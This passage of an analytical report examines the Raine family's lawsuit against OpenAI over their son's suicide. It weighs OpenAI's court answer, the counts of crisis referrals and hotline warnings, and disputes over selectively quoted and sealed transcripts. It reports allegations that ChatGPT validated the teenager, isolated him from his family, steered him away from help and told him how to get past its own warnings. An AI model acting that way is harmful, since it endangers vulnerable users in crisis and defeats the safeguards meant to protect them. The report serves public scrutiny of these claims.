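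The full transcripts could test both explanations. If the harmful replies came mostly after many messages, following earlier refusals or crisis referrals, that would support OpenAI's account. If they were just as common near the start of new conversations, the fault would more likely lie in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

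## November 2025 onward: OpenAI's answer and the fuller record

OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint on 25 November 2025, along with the chat transcripts. It filed the transcripts under seal, so the public learned OpenAI's side mainly from the parts of the answer that journalists quoted that week. Those parts mostly summarise Adam's messages instead of quoting them. The summaries are by OpenAI's lawyers and need the same caution as the excerpts the Raines' lawyers chose.

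OpenAI called the death a tragedy but wrote that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025). The chat history cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, so it cannot prove either OpenAI's claim or his parents' belief that he would have lived.

OpenAI also has a fallback argument in case a court finds otherwise. "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, its lawyers blame Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted by Futurism. They also argue that the harm came at least partly from his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care", and from other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 1001rss' copy of an NBC News report.

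Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* presents the misuse as a "potential cause", but OpenAI's wording is more conditional. Lawyers often list defences this way because a defendant who leaves one out of the answer may lose the right to raise it later. OpenAI's list includes "unforeseeable use", which looks hard to defend because the company had already published sample replies to suicidal users, so it expected some people in Adam's state to write to ChatGPT.

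OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use. According to PolitiFact, those terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Edelson called the answer "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to "find fault in everyone else". Under California law, the Raines would have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, but not that it was the only cause. A jury could still assign part of the responsibility to others.

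### Suicidal thoughts before ChatGPT

OpenAI's lawyers, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), say Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, quote him dating those thoughts to about the age of 11, which would be four or five years before he used ChatGPT. Both sides rely on Adam's account and accept that the thoughts came first, but they disagree about what ChatGPT contributed once he began to discuss them.

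A history of suicidal thoughts is a serious risk factor, but most people with that history do not die by suicide, and it does not explain why Adam's crisis came in the spring of 2025. The Raines can point out that all four attempts he reported came after months of heavy ChatGPT use. OpenAI can reply that he was also ill and isolated at home during those months. The timing alone cannot separate the influence of ChatGPT from that of his illness and isolation.

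Adam's history could also strengthen the Raines' case. They allege that OpenAI knew its product's emotional features would endanger vulnerable minors, and a boy who had been suicidal for years fits that description. Once he had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, the risk was a reason for it to reply more cautiously.

OpenAI also says that Adam consulted other sources. If he found similar information elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers about methods may have made less difference to the outcome. But other sources would not explain ChatGPT's replies about his brother and mother, which drew on what he had told it about them.

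### The claim that others ignored him

According to OpenAI's lawyers, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored his cries for help. The lawyers do not say that anyone else confirmed either claim.

The closest passages in the complaint concern the sign his mother did not notice and the one he wanted to leave in his room. Neither shows a person refusing a spoken request for help, though OpenAI may be relying on messages the Raines do not quote.

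OpenAI also describes Adam's signs of distress as "obvious". This argument is awkward for OpenAI because Adam had told ChatGPT directly that he was suicidal, which was far more explicit than anything his family could have noticed at home. Matthew Raine, who read the messages only after his son had died, said of them that "it's crystal clear when you start reading it", according to The Independent. He said Adam had needed "an immediate, 72-hour whole intervention", not a pep talk.

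### More than 100 referrals and 74 hotline warnings

OpenAI's best factual point is that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. The Raines' lawyers mention crisis referrals in the complaint but quote few of them, so someone who read only the complaint could easily underestimate how often they appeared. J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". "Everything" is too strong, given the warnings and the March reply that supported Adam's hesitation about suicide.

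The family does not deny the referrals. In his Senate testimony, Raine called them "cursory hotline resources" and said that ChatGPT always kept helping and engaging with his son. According to the Oman Observer's copy of a New York Times report, the helpline messages Raine had described to the Times appeared particularly when Adam asked for specific information about methods. If that pattern holds across the transcripts, the referrals may have been less common when Adam wrote about loneliness or his family, the conversations in which the Raines say ChatGPT isolated him.

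OpenAI says Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT itself invited this by telling him how to get past the warnings.

In December 2025, The Washington Post published an analysis of Adam's account, in which it counted 74 hotline warnings. Storyboard18 gives the period as December to April, which works out to about four warnings a week. It attributes the Post's figures to the lawsuit, while the Free Press Journal attributes them to account data from the family's lawyers.

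i24NEWS's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT played role in teen’s sucide* is less clear about who did the work. By its wording, the lawyers may have given the Post a finished analysis and not only the data. Reporters who count from the original messages can catch a lawyer's mistake, whereas reporters who receive finished totals have to trust them. i24NEWS does not say which messages the Post's reporters could read, or whether they compared the data with OpenAI's copy. It also misspells the family's name throughout, so its figures deserve some caution.

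The Post's figure of 74 and OpenAI's total of more than 100 can both be correct. The Post counted hotline warnings, while OpenAI also counted replies that directed Adam to people he trusted. i24NEWS lists family members, trusted individuals and emergency services among the contacts ChatGPT suggested. If OpenAI's total includes all 74 hotline warnings, at least 27 other replies suggested a different kind of help. The two counts may also cover different periods. A reply that gave a hotline number and urged Adam to tell a parent could count once or twice, depending on the method.

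OpenAI's total also depends on how strongly a reply had to urge Adam to contact someone before it was counted. A generous count could include the reply about the sign in his room, which ended by mentioning talking to someone but as a whole steered him away from help. The total would be more informative if it separated replies that urged him to contact someone immediately from those that mentioned it as an option.

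Even a strict count of the referrals would help both sides. Each one is evidence that ChatGPT responded to a sign of danger as OpenAI says it should, but also that it kept detecting the danger while the conversations continued. By the fiftieth hotline warning, OpenAI had good reason to doubt that another would be enough. i24NEWS reports that the company declined to comment on whether its automated safety alerts had led to any internal action or human review.

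The analysis also gives a higher figure for Adam's use of ChatGPT than the complaint does. By March he was averaging five hours a day on it, according to i24NEWS, compared with the 3.7 hours that the Raines' lawyers allege. Part of the difference may come from how each side measured time. Timestamps show when messages were sent, but not how long someone spent reading or thinking between them, so anyone who converts them into hours has to decide how long a gap ends a session.

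i24NEWS also reports that ChatGPT used terms related to suicide at 20 times Adam's rate. The lawyers' own count in the complaint puts the ratio at about six to one for the word "suicide". The Post included at least one other term, and i24NEWS seems to be describing only the period around March, so the two ratios do not necessarily conflict.

### Selective quotation and the sealed transcripts

OpenAI does not appear to claim that the Raines invented any of the messages. In August 2025 it confirmed to NBC News that the quoted chat logs were accurate but said they lacked "full context", according to The Independent. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day the company filed its answer, says the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context" and that the answer provided this context.

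The charge of selective quotation is partly right, because the Raines' lawyers left out most of the chats and cut text from several important replies. The omissions matter most where the missing text could change the meaning of a quotation. That is possible where a quotation stops before any crisis referral, but less likely in the reply about the sign in Adam's room.

The context that journalists quoted from OpenAI's answer mostly concerns Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, the people he said had ignored him and the total number of referrals. This context is relevant to the cause of his death and to how ChatGPT usually responded, but it does not include the sentences missing from the replies that the Raines object to most. To show that the Raines' lawyers misrepresented one of those replies, OpenAI would need to produce the whole reply and the messages around it.

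OpenAI was selective too, and gave the sensitivity of the evidence as its reason. It said it had limited what it cited publicly and had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. This protected details about Adam and his family. It also meant that the public could not compare OpenAI's public description of his life with what he had written, although the court could.

On 17 December 2025, OpenAI updated its statement to say that the Raines had chosen to keep only "a select portion" of the transcripts under seal, and that it would follow the court's decision on what should become public. It did not say which portion. California courts presume that their records are open, and a judge who seals one has to find an interest strong enough to override that presumption. The family's choice removed one likely objection to releasing the rest of the transcripts, but did not by itself make them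 public.

It also weakens the suspicion that the Raines quoted selectively because the full conversations would damage their case. If they had feared the missing context, they would have had a reason to keep most of it sealed. The portion they withheld could still matter, though they may have withheld it because it was painful or concerned other relatives.

News outlets do not appear to have reported any release of the transcripts in 2026. The coordinated cases were paused in February, which may have delayed a decision. On 3 December, a federal judge rejected most of OpenAI's request to seal another user's chats, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), but that order does not decide what happens to Adam's.

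The fuller material published by PolitiFact and the Post came largely from the family and their lawyers. It does not contradict the messages quoted in the complaint, but the number of hotline warnings and Adam's longer message about his brother make the lawyers' account less one-sided.
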